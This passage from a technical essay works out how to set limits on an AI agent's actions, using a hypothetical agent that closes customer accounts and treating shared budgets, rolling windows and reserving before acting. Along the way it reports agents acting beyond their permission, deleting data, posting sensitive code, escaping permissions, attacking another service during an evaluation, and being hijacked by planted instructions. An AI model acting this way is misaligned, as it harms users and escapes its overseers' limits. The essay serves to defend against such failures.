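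That limit would have had to count files rather than tool calls. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, on the French site Developpez.com, reports that the deletions came from a clean-up script the agent had written. Running a script can take a single tool call, so counting calls might have given a total of one here too.

The speed rule does not help in the PocketOS case, because the first action did all the damage and even an instant reaction would have come too late. In *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), Crane describes watching the nine seconds pass on screen and then getting texts because systems were going down.

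Detection lag also matters after the agent has stopped, because the chance to undo its work may expire. With Railway's 48-hour deletion delay, a volume that an agent deleted on Friday evening could be recovered if somebody noticed on Saturday, but not if nobody noticed until Monday morning. The designer should therefore compare the time it takes to notice a mistake with the time available to reverse it.

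### Losses in different units

An agent that can pay invoices, e-mail customers and delete records can lose money, expose people's information or destroy data by mistake. A designer may want to combine these harms into a single score.

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, calculate such a score for an AI system that repairs online services. Before a repair runs, a simulation estimates which other services it would disrupt. The blast radius B is the sum, over all services within three steps of the repaired one, of each service's share of traffic multiplied by the fraction of the simulated time for which it would work badly. A second formula combines B with reversibility:

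Confidence = 1 − (B / B_max)(1 − r)

B_max is the largest blast radius among the candidate repairs, and r is a reversibility score between 0 and 1. For example, reverting a configuration scores 0.9 and restarting a service scores 0.1. Repairs with a confidence of at least 0.6 run automatically, and a person reviews the rest.

In 500 trials on a test system, 5.2% of previously healthy services were working badly after repairs checked by the method, compared with 25.6% when the language model's repairs ran unchecked, but 35% of actions had to go to a person. The blast radius is easy to add up because all the damage is measured in one unit, disrupted service.

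Combining blast radius with reversibility lets a high reversibility score outweigh even the largest blast radius. B can never exceed B_max, so reverting a configuration always has a confidence of at least 0.9 and will run automatically, however many services it would disrupt.

Measuring harm in money can hide losses in the same way. A company can reasonably price a clerk's hour or a lost sale. It can also price a leaked medical record, perhaps based on the likely fine, but paying the fine does not make the information secret again, and the patient bears much of the harm. If the company prices each leaked record at $100 and sets a limit of $10,000, the limit allows the agent to leak 100 records.

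A designer can rank losses instead of pricing them. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an agent's actions by whether they are reversible, whether they affect anyone besides the user and whether they give somebody new access. The designer can use such grades to decide which actions need their own check. But the grades can't be added into a total, because they only put actions in order and don't show how many minor actions equal one serious one.

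Instead of using a common budget, a company can keep a separate running total and limit for each unit, such as dollars paid or records deleted, and check each individual action for any loss it would not accept even once. A manager can judge limits of $10,000 in payments and 500 deleted records without knowing what a record is worth, though the two limits together may imply a price. With separate limits, paying out less does not allow more deletions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) supports a common budget by giving every resource a blast-radius value between 0 and 1.

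### The assessment for the account-closing agent

The account-closing agent has only one tool that changes anything, the one that closes accounts, so the designer needs to assess only that.

Suppose that closing an account locks the customer out at once, and that 30 days later another program deletes the customer's order history and saved documents. Customers who still use their accounts sign in about once a month on average, at random times. In the clean-up, the agent closes 40,000 accounts in four hours, or 10,000 an hour. As before, the clerks can reopen 40 accounts a day. The assessment then looks like this:

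| Question | Everyday work | Clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| What can one call change? | One account, usually with one user but sometimes with hundreds | The same |
| What is the unit of damage? | Customers locked out | The same |
| What can the clerks undo? | Any closure they hear about within 30 days | At most 1,200 closures in 30 days |
| How fast is the agent? | 50 closures a day | 10,000 closures an hour |
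| How long is the detection lag? | About 30 days for a single mistake | Probably longer than the job |
| How many closures come before a stop? | About 1,500 | All 40,000 |

The clean-up can lag because few customers discover the error at first. Suppose the mobile app's sign-ins are missing again, so a tenth of the closures are wrong. After one hour, with three more to go before the agent finishes, 1,000 customers have wrongly lost their accounts. An average of 500 were locked out over that hour, each with a 1 in 720 chance per hour of trying to sign in. The expected number of attempts is therefore 500 / 720, or about 0.7, and there is an even chance that nobody has tried at all. The first person who does will probably write to a clerk, who will reopen the account without looking for a wider problem.

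The residual loss per mistake depends on whether a clerk repairs it in time. Suppose reopening an account takes $5 of a clerk's time, losing a customer costs the company $200, and one customer in ten leaves even after a prompt repair. The average loss is then 5 + 0.1 × 200 = $25. After 30 days, the reopened account is empty. If half of these customers leave, the average loss is 5 + 0.5 × 200 = $105, plus whatever the documents were worth to their owner, which the company cannot easily estimate.

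If the agent makes 40 unrelated mistakes and the customers notice within the month, the clean-up costs the company about $1,000. If it wrongly closes 4,000 accounts, the clerks can save at most 1,200 before the deletion date, and the other 2,800 are lost. At $25 for each saved account and $105 for each lost one, the loss is 1,200 × 25 + 2,800 × 105 = $324,000. A hundred times as many mistakes cost 324 times as much because the clerks don't have time to reverse most of them.

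Waghmare and Sufi's classes apply to one call at a time, so they do not capture this effect. Every closure would also fall in R3, because it removes access and a clerk has to reverse it, and their default policy would require a person to approve each one. Approving 40,000 closures would take the 333 hours of work that the company wants to avoid. Since the clerks can repair a limited number of mistakes at a small, known cost, the company can sensibly treat closures like R2 and allow a budget of them.

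The assessment also shows some cheap ways to limit the damage. If the company kept the data for a year, the clerks could restore all 4,000 accounts at $25 each, which would reduce the loss to $100,000, or somewhat more if the long wait drove customers away. A tool for reopening accounts in bulk would shorten the wait. An automatic e-mail to each customer whose account closes would bring the first complaints within minutes or hours, perhaps while the agent was still working.

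The threshold should count closed accounts, because most closures affect one customer and cost about the same to fix. But closing an account that a whole business shares could lock out 300 people and would add only one to the total, so the company should have a person approve each of those closures separately.

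## Choosing the number

The threshold for the account-closing agent will be a number of closed accounts. To decide how many the agent may close before a person must approve, the designer needs to estimate the agent's error rate, decide how many wrong closures the company can accept, and assume how many wrong closures a single fault could cause. The assumption about faults matters far more than the error rate.

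### Estimating the error rate

The 0.1% error rate used so far is an assumption. To measure the actual rate, the company could pick 1,000 past closures at random and have a clerk check each one against something other than the sign-in record, such as recent payments. At half a minute each, this takes a little over eight hours. Even if the clerk finds no mistakes, the true rate could be above zero, because an agent that rarely errs will often get 1,000 closures right by luck.

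The rule of three says how far above zero it could be. If N independent trials contain no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)^N, the chance of N correct closures in a row at error rate p, to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 1,000 closures the upper limit is 0.3%, and at that rate the clean-up would contain 120 mistakes, three times the 40 that the company expects. Other numbers of trials give:

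| Trials without an error | Highest plausible error rate | Mistakes at that rate in 40,000 closures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | about 10,400 |
| 59 | 5% | 2,000 |
| 598 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 120 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 40 |

The figure for ten trials comes from *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) by Taneja and Weber, who work for a company that makes software for controlling agents. The paper uses it to criticise the practice of letting an agent act alone after ten approvals in a row, because ten clean trials are too little evidence to rule out even a failure rate of one in four. The 25.9% figure is not the chance that the eleventh action is wrong, which is one in 12, or 8.3%, if every error rate was equally likely beforehand.

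Researchers can also use the rule in reverse to work out how many runs a test needs. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agents' reliability, estimates that it needs a few hundred runs without damage to show that the probability of damage is below 1%. A vendor's claim of 0% errors is therefore hard to interpret without the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a reported 0% may be a small number rounded down. If the clerk finds one mistake in the 1,000 closures, the upper limit on the error rate rises to 0.47%, which would mean about 190 mistakes in the clean-up.

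All these figures assume independent trials. If the mobile app's sign-ins go missing on one afternoon in a hundred, 1,000 closures from a single afternoon count as one trial of that fault. The company would need 299 afternoons without the fault to be 95% confident that it occurs on fewer than one in a hundred. Sampling closures from many different days helps, but a year of ordinary work barely provides enough days.

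Taneja and Weber also point out that if a person approved each past closure and rejected the bad ones, the agent's clean record is partly due to the reviewer. That makes it weak evidence of how the agent will do without one. The company should count every closure the agent proposed, including those the reviewer rejected.

### Rates per run and rates per action

A company that has not yet used its agent may look for a published error rate instead, and 19.2% is a tempting one. It comes from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), in which Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and UNC-Chapel Hill measured how often agents do things their users have not authorised.

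They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had overstepped and built 286 tasks from them. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it and a list of unauthorised actions. In one task, a user wants to know why a program will not compile and lets the agent read a forum but not post there. An agent posted a reply containing sensitive code and then reported the correct fix. The tasks run on simulated services, where agents can overstep without harming anyone, and a simulated user answers the agent's questions.

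Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), once per combination. This gave 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. An AI judge found at least one listed unauthorised action in 1,315 runs (19.2%), and the rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst. The judge agreed with a human on 97 of 100 sampled runs.

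The 19.2% is a rate per run. Each run could last up to 35 turns, and a run with one unauthorised action counted the same as a run with a hundred. If the agent did the whole clean-up in one run, 19.2% would be the chance that it oversteps at least once. Multiplying 19.2% by 40,000 closures to get 7,680 mistakes would treat every closure as a separate run.

Converting the 19.2% rate per run into a rate per action requires the number of actions in a run. If a run has k actions, each with the same independent chance p of being unauthorised, then 1 − (1 − p)^k = 0.192. With ten actions, p is 2.1%, and with 35 it is 0.6%. This conversion is doubtful, because the runs do not look independent. Zhang and colleagues repeated 30 of the tasks three times with all 24 combinations. If every run had an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, about 47% of the 720 pairings of task and agent would have overstepped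 at least once in three runs, but only 24.3% did. Evidently, the same agent overstepped repeatedly on some tasks and not at all on others.

The benchmark's tasks are also designed to provoke oversteps, so the rate in ordinary work may be much lower. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports overstep rates of 43% to 61% for the most capable models tested. But every task offers a tempting unauthorised shortcut, and an automated check accepted a task only if agents took such a shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs. The paper describes the benchmark as a stress test and says it does not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

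The rate also depends on how a company arranges its agents. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the same 600 office tasks to single agents and to hierarchies in which supervising agents delegate to others. Averaged over five models, single agents took an action that the user had reserved for approval in 0.4% of tasks, and three-level hierarchies did so in 19.8%. When a strong model supervised cheaper ones, the rate across all the hierarchies was 24.9%, compared with 1.0% when the strong model did all the work. To get an error rate for its own limit, a company therefore has to count mistakes per closure in the system it will run, with the same models, tools and instructions.

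### From a tolerated loss to a limit

Suppose the company can accept 20 wrong closures. They would cost about $500 at $25 each, and the clerks could reopen the accounts in half a day. If a share f of the agent's closures is wrong, it reaches 20 mistakes after 20 / f closures, so that is the limit:

| Assumption | Share wrong | Limit | Batches in the clean-up | Everyday work (50 a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
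| Average errors only | 0.1% | 20,000 | 2 | Never stops |
| A fault that hits a tenth of the batch | 10% | 200 | 200 | Never stops |
| A fault that hits everything | 100% | 20 | 2,000 | Stops twice a day |

The same tolerated loss can give a limit of 20,000, 200 or 20, a thousandfold range. Better statistics on the error rate would change the limit much less. If the company knows only that the rate is below 0.3%, the limit falls from 20,000 to about 6,700. Even if the rate is exactly 0.1% and errors are independent, the agent has a 44% chance of making more than 20 mistakes in 20,000 closures, so a company that wants to be 95% sure of staying within 20 mistakes would stop at about 14,000 closures.

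By the same calculation, the limit of 500 borrowed from Microsoft keeps mistakes to 20 only if no fault can affect more than 4% of the closures.

To choose the share, the designer can list plausible faults and estimate how much of a batch each would spoil. Missing sign-ins from the mobile app would spoil 10%, and losing the rule about open orders 5%. If someone gave the agent a list of active customers by mistake, every closure would be wrong.

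Deliberate attacks can come close to that last case. Mohammadi examined public records of agents that had encountered planted instructions, which are commands an attacker hides in text the agent will read. For each of 35 such instructions, the records covered at least 20 runs of agents doing various jobs for their users. On average, 84% of the runs with the same instruction produced the same kind of outside effect, such as a payment or a deletion. At 84%, the limit would be about 24.

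If another check can catch the worst fault on the list, the company does not have to base the limit on that fault. Checking ten names before the clean-up starts takes five minutes and would almost certainly show if the list was of active customers. The designer can then base the limit on the next worst fault, the missing app sign-ins, which gives 200. A limit of 20 would interrupt everyday work twice a day, and the clerks would soon resent the interruptions.

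Closing 40,000 accounts in batches of 200 takes 200 approvals, but the reviewer does not have to check every account. If a tenth of the closures in a batch are wrong, a random sample of 30 has at least a 95% chance of including a mistake. At half a minute per check, sampling 30 accounts from every batch takes 50 hours, compared with 333 hours for checking them all.

Check results can also justify larger batches. If the reviewer checks 100 random closures and finds nothing wrong, the rule of three puts the share of mistakes below 3%, so the next batch could contain 20 / 0.03 = 667 closures. This works only if the agent takes accounts in random order, so that the remaining ones resemble those already checked. It also doesn't protect against a fault that appears later, such as the agent losing a rule when its context window fills after 400 accounts.

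When the limit is in money, the designer must also decide how much each action adds to the running total. In Mohammadi's simulation of purchasing agents, the company recovered 75% of a purchase's value on average, but sometimes much less. Each purchase therefore added 52% of its value to the total, a loss that only one purchase in 20 would exceed. With the limit set to the tolerated loss of $250,000, actual losses stayed within the limit in all 300 runs and averaged 48% of it. Halving the limit still let through 93% of ordinary purchases, while doubling it pushed losses above the tolerated amount in up to 33% of runs.

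These results depended on the 52% being high enough. In another test, the event that made all the agents buy at once also cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%. Losses then exceeded the tolerated amount in 59% of runs, even though the running total never passed its limit. A shared fault can make mistakes more expensive as well as more common.

### Counts, percentages and normal volume

A limit of 200 closures is an absolute count, so the designer can say how much harm it allows. But like Microsoft's default of 500 deletions, it does not adjust to the size of the business.

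A percentage limit adjusts to the size of the company. A limit of 1% of all accounts allows three deletions in a company with 300 accounts and 3,000 in one with 300,000. The percentage must be calculated from a total that the agent's own workload does not change, such as the number of accounts at the start of the day. If the limit were 1% of the batch, a larger batch would let the agent do more damage.

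Error budgets have this weakness. In *The CASE Framework* (2026), a company sets a target for the share of an agent's decisions that must be acceptable, and the budget is the number of failures that the target allows:

Budget = (1 − target) × number of decisions

As failures use up the budget, the agent loses autonomy and people review more of its work. With a target of 99.9%, the budget for the clean-up is 40 failures. A job ten times as large has a budget of 400, but the clerks can still reopen only 40 accounts a day.

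A company can also calculate what percentage of actions is worth reviewing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the expected cost per action as

Cost = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

where a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how much errors spread through later unreviewed actions. The cheapest share is a = (c − h) / (2βh), provided the result lies between 0 and 1. In its example, if the harm is a third of the cost of review, the company should review about a fifth of actions. If the harm is four-fifths of the cost, it should review more than nine-tenths. The formula is useful for deciding whether review is worth paying for, but it gives a share of the work and places no ceiling on the total damage.

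A third kind of limit is based on the agent's normal behavior. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) sets alarms at k standard deviations from the average, which is measured over a period when staff have confirmed that the system works properly. These alarms monitor the quality of an agent's decisions, but the same calculation works for volume. If the account-closing agent averages 50 closures a day with a standard deviation of 10, then k = 4 gives a limit of 50 + 4 × 10 = 90 closures a day.

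A higher k causes fewer false alarms but misses more real faults. In Aldridge and Krawciw's simulation of a fraud-detection system that starts to treat one group of customers unfairly, raising k from 3 to 4 increased the average delay before the alarm from 18 batches of transactions to 35. At k = 5, the alarm missed one fault in five. False alarms were already below 0.5% at k = 3, so k = 3 was the better setting for that system.

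Normal volume helps identify unusual activity but is a poor guide to how much harm that activity could do. If an agent normally closes 5,000 accounts a day, this method gives a limit above 5,000, even if a single fault could make all of those closures wrong. If the company keeps recalculating the average, the limit also rises as the workload slowly grows. For the account-closing agent with a normal volume of 50, a limit of 90 would interrupt busy days whose risk the company can accept, since a fault that affects a tenth of 90 closures causes only nine mistakes. The company can keep the limit at 200, four times the normal volume, because the same fault would then cause no more than 20 mistakes.

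### Limiting attempts at one task

Some harms are so bad that even one is intolerable, and the designer can only limit the probability that one occurs. For example, if the account-closing agent keeps trying and failing to open a customer's order history, it may eventually use a password that nobody authorised it to use. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) gives a formula for the largest number of attempts that keeps the probability of such an event within a chosen limit.

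A hazard is the probability that something happens at a given attempt, if the run has not already ended. In Bouke's model, four kinds of event can end a run:

- s is the hazard that the agent completes the task with permission.
- g is the hazard that it stops safely, by giving up or asking a person.
- e is the hazard of an escape, an action outside the agent's permission that takes effect.
- d is the hazard that an outside monitor stops the run.

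Their sum is h = s + g + e + d. The run survives the first t − 1 attempts with probability (1 − h)^(t − 1), so it ends in an escape at attempt t with probability e(1 − h)^(t − 1). Adding this up over K attempts gives the probability of an escape within K attempts:

F(K) = (e / h)(1 − (1 − h)^K)

If ε (epsilon) is the highest probability of an escape that the company will tolerate, the largest permissible number of attempts is

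K_max = ln(1 − εh / e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down

If ε is at least e / h, the formula does not apply and no limit is needed, because the probability would stay within ε even with unlimited attempts.

For example, suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a 7% chance that the agent gives up, a 2% chance that a monitor stops it and a 1% chance of an escape. Then h is 0.2, and unlimited attempts would end in an escape 5% of the time. If the company tolerates 4%, K_max is ln(0.2) / ln(0.8) = 7.2, so the agent may try seven times. If the order history no longer exists, the agent cannot succeed and s is zero. The limit then falls to four attempts, and the chance of an escape with unlimited attempts doubles to 10%.

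The formula assumes that the hazards stay the same from one attempt to the next and do not depend on how many attempts the company allows. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. An agent may try riskier methods after the safe ones fail, or behave differently when its context indicates that it has one attempt left. In that case, Bouke advises estimating the hazards separately for each attempt, under the limit that the company will use, and adding up the resulting probabilities. A limit derived this way doesn't apply to other settings.

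Impossible tasks are a concern. In at least six of the 22 incidents Bouke examined, the agent could not have completed its task within its permissions. In another case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Bouke calculated from OpenAI's figures that tasks no model had ever solved were 47 times as likely as the others to come up on the agents' hidden message board.

Companies will also struggle to find values for the hazards. Bouke checked 102 published evaluations of agents and found that none recorded everything needed to estimate every hazard. Seventy-nine did not separate runs that used up their attempts from runs that failed in other ways. A company would have to estimate the hazards from its own logs. The rule of three applies there too, so a hazard could still be as high as 1% after 300 attempts without an escape.

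The model also ends each run at the first escape, whereas the account-closing agent can continue after a wrong closure. The model therefore suits a limit on retries, which can be used alongside the limit on closures. If ten agents make seven attempts each and their runs are independent, the probability that at least one escapes is 33%.

### How European payment rules set their limits

European payment law sets thresholds in two quite different ways. A customer who pays online normally has to pass strong customer authentication, which means proving their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a code sent to a phone. Doing this for every small purchase would be tiresome, so the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets payment providers skip it in certain cases.

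Article 16 lets a customer make an online payment of up to EUR 30 without authenticating if their previous payments since the last authentication total no more than EUR 100 or number no more than five. After that, the customer has to authenticate again, and the running total restarts from zero. Contactless payments in shops follow the same pattern with higher limits of EUR 50 per payment and EUR 150 in total. The UK's official legislation site still showed all these amounts in August 2026, though its text leaves out any changes by the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator.

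Whether the limit is an amount or a count changes what a thief with a stolen card number can do. The thief could make a hundred payments of EUR 1 under the EUR 100 limit, but only a few under the five-payment limit, though each of those could be for EUR 30. Both limits are checked against previous payments only, so they permit one more payment than they seem to. A customer who has spent exactly EUR 100 can still make a payment of EUR 30, for a total of EUR 130. Under the count, a sixth payment can bring the total to EUR 180. A designer who wants an exact limit should include the proposed action in the total before comparing it with the limit.

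Article 18 lets a provider exempt larger payments from authentication if its fraud rate is low enough. A table in the regulation's annex sets a reference fraud rate for each maximum payment amount, and the provider's own rate for that type of payment must be no higher. The provider must also check each payment as it happens for warning signs such as unusual spending, malware or a suspicious location.

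The regulation defines the fraud rate precisely, which makes it harder to manipulate:

Fraud rate = value of fraudulent payments / value of all payments

Both values cover online payments of the same type over the previous 90 days. Fraudulent payments count in full even if the provider recovers the money, so the rate measures control failures by value rather than the residual loss. The calculation also includes payments that customers authenticated, so low fraud among these can hide high fraud among the exempt payments. If 90% of the money moves with authentication, at a fraud rate of 0.01%, and the other 10% moves without it, at 0.5%, the overall rate is only 0.059%. Providers must record the figures for each exemption separately, but the overall rate determines whether they may use this exemption.

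A provider whose rate rises above the reference rate must tell its regulator immediately. After two consecutive quarters above the reference rate, it must stop using the exemption for the affected range of amounts. It may resume once it has given the regulator evidence of one quarter at or below the reference rate. The six-month delay makes sense for fraud that varies from month to month, but an agent could finish its clean-up hundreds of times before such a rule took effect.

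The low-value exemption works without knowledge of the fraud rate because it caps the total a thief can take before the next authentication. The exemption for larger payments, in Article 18, rewards providers that control fraud well but doesn't cap the total. An agent's designer could combine the two by raising the limit on closures when the measured error rate falls, up to a fixed maximum. The maximum is necessary because a 90-day record can miss rare faults. A fault with a 1% chance of occurring each day has a 40% chance of not appearing in that time.

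### A ceiling on each action and on the total

Aldridge and Krawciw propose a similar pair of limits for agents that deal with customers, for example by granting refunds, changing credit limits or settling disputes. They call the proposal bounded action authority. Every action a has a size v(a), usually an amount of money, and an agent s may carry it out alone only if

v(a) ≤ κ(s)

where κ (kappa) is the ceiling for a single action by that agent. A person decides on anything larger. The second limit applies to the total:

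Sum of v(a) over the last Δ ≤ K(s)

Here Δ (delta) is the length of the window and K(s) is the limit on the agent's total activity within it. If the total exceeds K(s), the agent may not act alone again until people have reviewed what happened.

A limit on single actions is useful even when the total is limited. If an agent can refund up to $1,000 in total, with no limit on each refund, it could lose the entire amount on one customer. If each refund is also limited to $50, losing that much would take at least 20 refunds. Both limits also work when the agent is confidently wrong, because they do not depend on an estimate of its confidence.

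Aldridge and Krawciw give no values for κ(s), K(s) or Δ, and they do not test the ceilings in their simulations. They recommend lower ceilings for agents that act without human involvement and whose actions are hard to reverse. They also want people outside the team that built the agent to set and review the numbers, since that team has an interest in letting the agent do more.

The method for closures can supply the missing values. Assume customers return none of the money. If a company would accept $500 in wrong refunds and a shared fault could make every refund wrong, K(s) should be $500. If the worst plausible fault affects a quarter of refunds by value, K(s) can be $2,000. The ceiling on one refund is the largest loss the company would accept without asking anyone. It has to be well below K(s), or one mistake could use up most of the total.

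The account-closing agent already has a limit on single actions, since a person approves the closure of any account that a whole business shares. It now also has a limit of 200 closures in total. The software should check the total before each closure, so that the agent asks for approval before the 201st.

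## Keeping a running total across agents and time

The designer has to decide which closures count towards the limit of 200. Suppose the company runs 40 copies of its account-closing agent to finish the backlog sooner, and each copy keeps its own running total. Each copy may close 200 accounts without approval, so together they may close 8,000. If the mobile app's sign-ins are missing, 800 of those closures are wrong, forty times the 20 the company can accept. The designer also has to decide how long a closure stays in the total and how to keep the total correct when many agents act at once.

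### Whose actions share a total

European banks faced the same question about small online payments, which a customer can make without authenticating until the running total reaches a limit. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, addressed it in *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits*, a published answer to a bank whose customers mostly have family accounts. The owner of such an account lets other people pay from it, some of whom have several cards. The bank asked whether each person had a separate limit, and whether each card did.

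The EBA answered that the limits apply to the account holder, not to each person who uses the account, because the law defines the payer as the person who holds the account. However, banks must calculate the total separately for each payment instrument. A second card therefore doubles the allowance, while a second person using the same card does not increase it.

Keeping a separate total for each card works fairly well against payment fraud, because a thief often has the number of only one card. But a fault shared by the company's agents affects all 40 copies at once, so keeping a separate total for each agent would work badly.

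A total for each agent is also easy to get around if anyone can start another agent at almost no cost. Let's Encrypt (2025) had this problem with the free certificates it issues to websites, since it asked for no contact details and could not tell its users apart. It decided to count certificates per registered domain per week, so a hundred new addresses under example.co.uk share one allowance. It chose domains because they are limited in number and cost money.

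Aldridge and Krawciw want companies to monitor the total across all agents that share a model or the software that carries out their actions, because the errors of such agents are correlated. For account closures, the simplest arrangement is for the software that closes the accounts to keep one total for all agents. Adding a 41st agent then speeds up the work without raising the number of accounts that agents can close without approval. The total can leave out closures by clerks, unless the clerks rely on the same sign-in record as the agents.

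### What a sub-agent inherits

An agent with a large job may hand parts of it to sub-agents. Suppose the account-closing agent has a limit of 200 closures, makes 150, and gives the rest of the list to a sub-agent. If the sub-agent's total starts from zero, it can close another 200 accounts, and before reaching the limit it can start a sub-agent of its own.

*Bounded Agents* prevents this with two rules. A sub-agent's limit can be no higher than its parent's, and its total starts at the amount its parent has already spent. What it may still do is

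Remaining allowance = limit − amount already spent

When a parent agent hands work to a sub-agent, the limit never rises and the amount used never falls, so the remaining allowance cannot grow. In the example, the sub-agent's running total starts at 150, which leaves it 50 closures. The paper uses this argument to prove that a sub-agent's blast radius is never larger than its parent's, however long the chain. Its software gave the expected result in all 99 test scenarios, which had chains of two to eight hand-overs.

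The proof covers a single chain, so it does not add up the actions of sub-agents working in parallel. If the agent starts two sub-agents after 150 closures, each inherits the 150 and may add 50 more, so the true total could reach 250. *Bounded Agents* also sets the budget at the start of a session and lists attacks spread over several sessions as a limitation.

Sub-agents that work in parallel have to share one total. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) attaches a budget to the owner's credentials, so every sub-agent that works under those credentials shares it. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running agents, counts each action toward the totals of the agent that takes it and all of that agent's ancestors. The two sub-agents would then both add to their parent's total, which would reach 200 after 50 more closures between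 them.

### When the total resets

A total that only grows would eventually stop all work, so old actions have to drop out of it. The simplest method is to reset the total to zero at midnight, but then the agents could close 200 accounts just before midnight and another 200 just after. At the clean-up's rate of 10,000 closures an hour, all 400 would take less than two and a half minutes. With a tenth of them wrong, that is 40 mistakes, twice what the company can accept.

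A rolling window solves this problem. The software records the time of each closure and counts those from the last 24 hours, so no 24-hour period can contain more than 200. Amazon's e-mail service also counts each customer's messages over a rolling 24 hours, according to AWS's *Managing your Amazon SES sending limits*.

Tony Finch, on the blog dotat.at (2026), objects that rolling windows require software to keep a log of recent activity, which Finch considers wasteful, and that users tend to repeat their earlier behaviour. Agents that made 200 closures at three o'clock can make another 200 at three o'clock the next day. The log may be a burden for a busy web server, but a company can easily store the times of a few hundred closures.

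Finch prefers a method that works like a refilling allowance. The allowance has a capacity β (beta), each action uses up some of it, and it refills at a steady rate r until it is full again. An agent can act only while enough remains. In any period of length t, the agents start with at most β and gain at most rt, and the allowance never falls below zero. So

Actions in time t ≤ β + rt

Parkinson and colleagues state this limit for a budget that controls extra access, such as permission to read a private code repository. The access uses up budget every minute the agent holds it, and the owner can approve more, which adds to the limit. In an invented example, an attacker takes over a coding agent whose budget has a capacity of 600 units and refills at 5 a minute. The agent requests one private repository after another and gets eight, holding each for 11 to 18 minutes before the budget runs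 out. Parkinson and colleagues point out that this limits exposure rather than harm, because an agent can leak a repository in seconds. If each closure uses one unit instead, the formula limits the number of closures directly.

The formula also exposes an easy mistake. A capacity of 200 with a refill of 200 a day allows 400 closures in 24 hours, as many as a reset at midnight. To keep every 24-hour period to 200, the capacity and one day's refill must add up to 200. The refill must also exceed the 50 closures of an average day, or a run of busy days will eventually use up the allowance. A capacity of 140 with a refill of 60 a day meets both conditions:

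| Rule | Most closures within a few minutes | Most in any 24 hours | Most in any 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 200, reset at midnight | 400 | 400 | 6,200 |
| Limit of 200 in a rolling 24 hours | 200 | 200 | 6,000 |
| Capacity of 140, refill of 60 a day | 140 | 200 | 1,940 |

The 30-day figures matter because the company may take about 30 days to learn that a closure was wrong. If a tenth of the closures are wrong, the rolling window allows up to 600 mistakes in that time and the refilling allowance up to 194.

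Mohammadi recommends short windows against bursts and long windows against campaigns, meaning harmful activity spread over time. In one test, a budget that reset in each of three windows let through 72% of a campaign paced to fit them. But a long window needs a carefully chosen limit, because a single budget for the whole period either stopped work or had no effect. The company can use both kinds of window by allowing 200 closures in any 24 hours and 2,000 in any 30 days, which leaves room for the usual 1,500 a month.

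Under the European payment rules, only authentication resets the total, so waiting never restores the allowance. The company could likewise reset the total only after a clerk has checked a sample of closures. At 50 closures a day, a clerk would spend 15 minutes checking 30 accounts every four days, and at most 200 closures would occur between checks.

A refilling allowance set for a purpose other than safety may be far too generous as a safety limit. *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* describes the allowances for customers who rent virtual servers from AWS, which AWS says are meant to keep the service running well and share it fairly. They usefully count the servers affected as well as the requests, but a customer can still delete 1,000 servers at once and then 20 more every second, so a faulty agent could delete 2,000 in 50 seconds. The allowance also applies separately in each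 Region, a geographical group of data centres, so a customer with servers in three Regions has three allowances.

### Reserving before acting

Suppose the total stands at 199 and all 40 agents check it at the same moment. Each finds room for one more closure and goes ahead, so the total ends at 239. Every agent followed the rule, but the software treated checking the total and adding to it as separate steps.

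Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced this problem with three sub-agents that shared a budget for calls to a language model. The budget was 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent, and each call cost 23. Every sub-agent checked the budget, made its call and then recorded the cost. While the first waited for the model's reply, the other two checked the budget and saw all 60 units still available. In all 30 trials, the three calls went ahead and cost a total of 69 units.

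In the corrected version, a sub-agent had to reserve the estimated cost before calling the model, and a lock let only one sub-agent at a time change the budget. The estimate was 31 units, so the first reservation left no room for a second, and spending stayed within the budget in all 30 trials. Khan set the model to answer as predictably as possible, so the 30 trials are little more than repeats of one demonstration. Still, the cause is clear, and the mistake also happens outside the laboratory. Khan collected 110 public reports about overspending agents and missing budget controls, and classed 11 of them as this kind of failure, although a second rater often sorted the reports differently.

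Reservations can hold back work that would have fitted within the budget. Two calls would have cost 46 of the 60 units, but the estimates allowed only one. When Khan gave each sub-agent a fixed third of the budget, or 20 units, none could start. With a budget of 100, each had 33 and all three finished. The default estimate in Khan's software reserved four to six times the actual cost on average. Asking the model's provider for an exact count brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added one to two seconds to each call. The account-closing agent avoids this trade-off because each closure adds exactly one to the total.

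A reservation has to cover the whole action. AWS's *Service quotas in Amazon SES* says the e-mail quota counts recipients rather than messages, so a message to 50 people uses 50. But according to an undated post on AWS's messaging blog, a message to several people would go through if any of the day's quota remained. With quota left for one recipient, a message to 50 people would exceed the limit by 49. If an agent can close accounts in bulk, the software should compare the size of the whole batch with the remaining quota.

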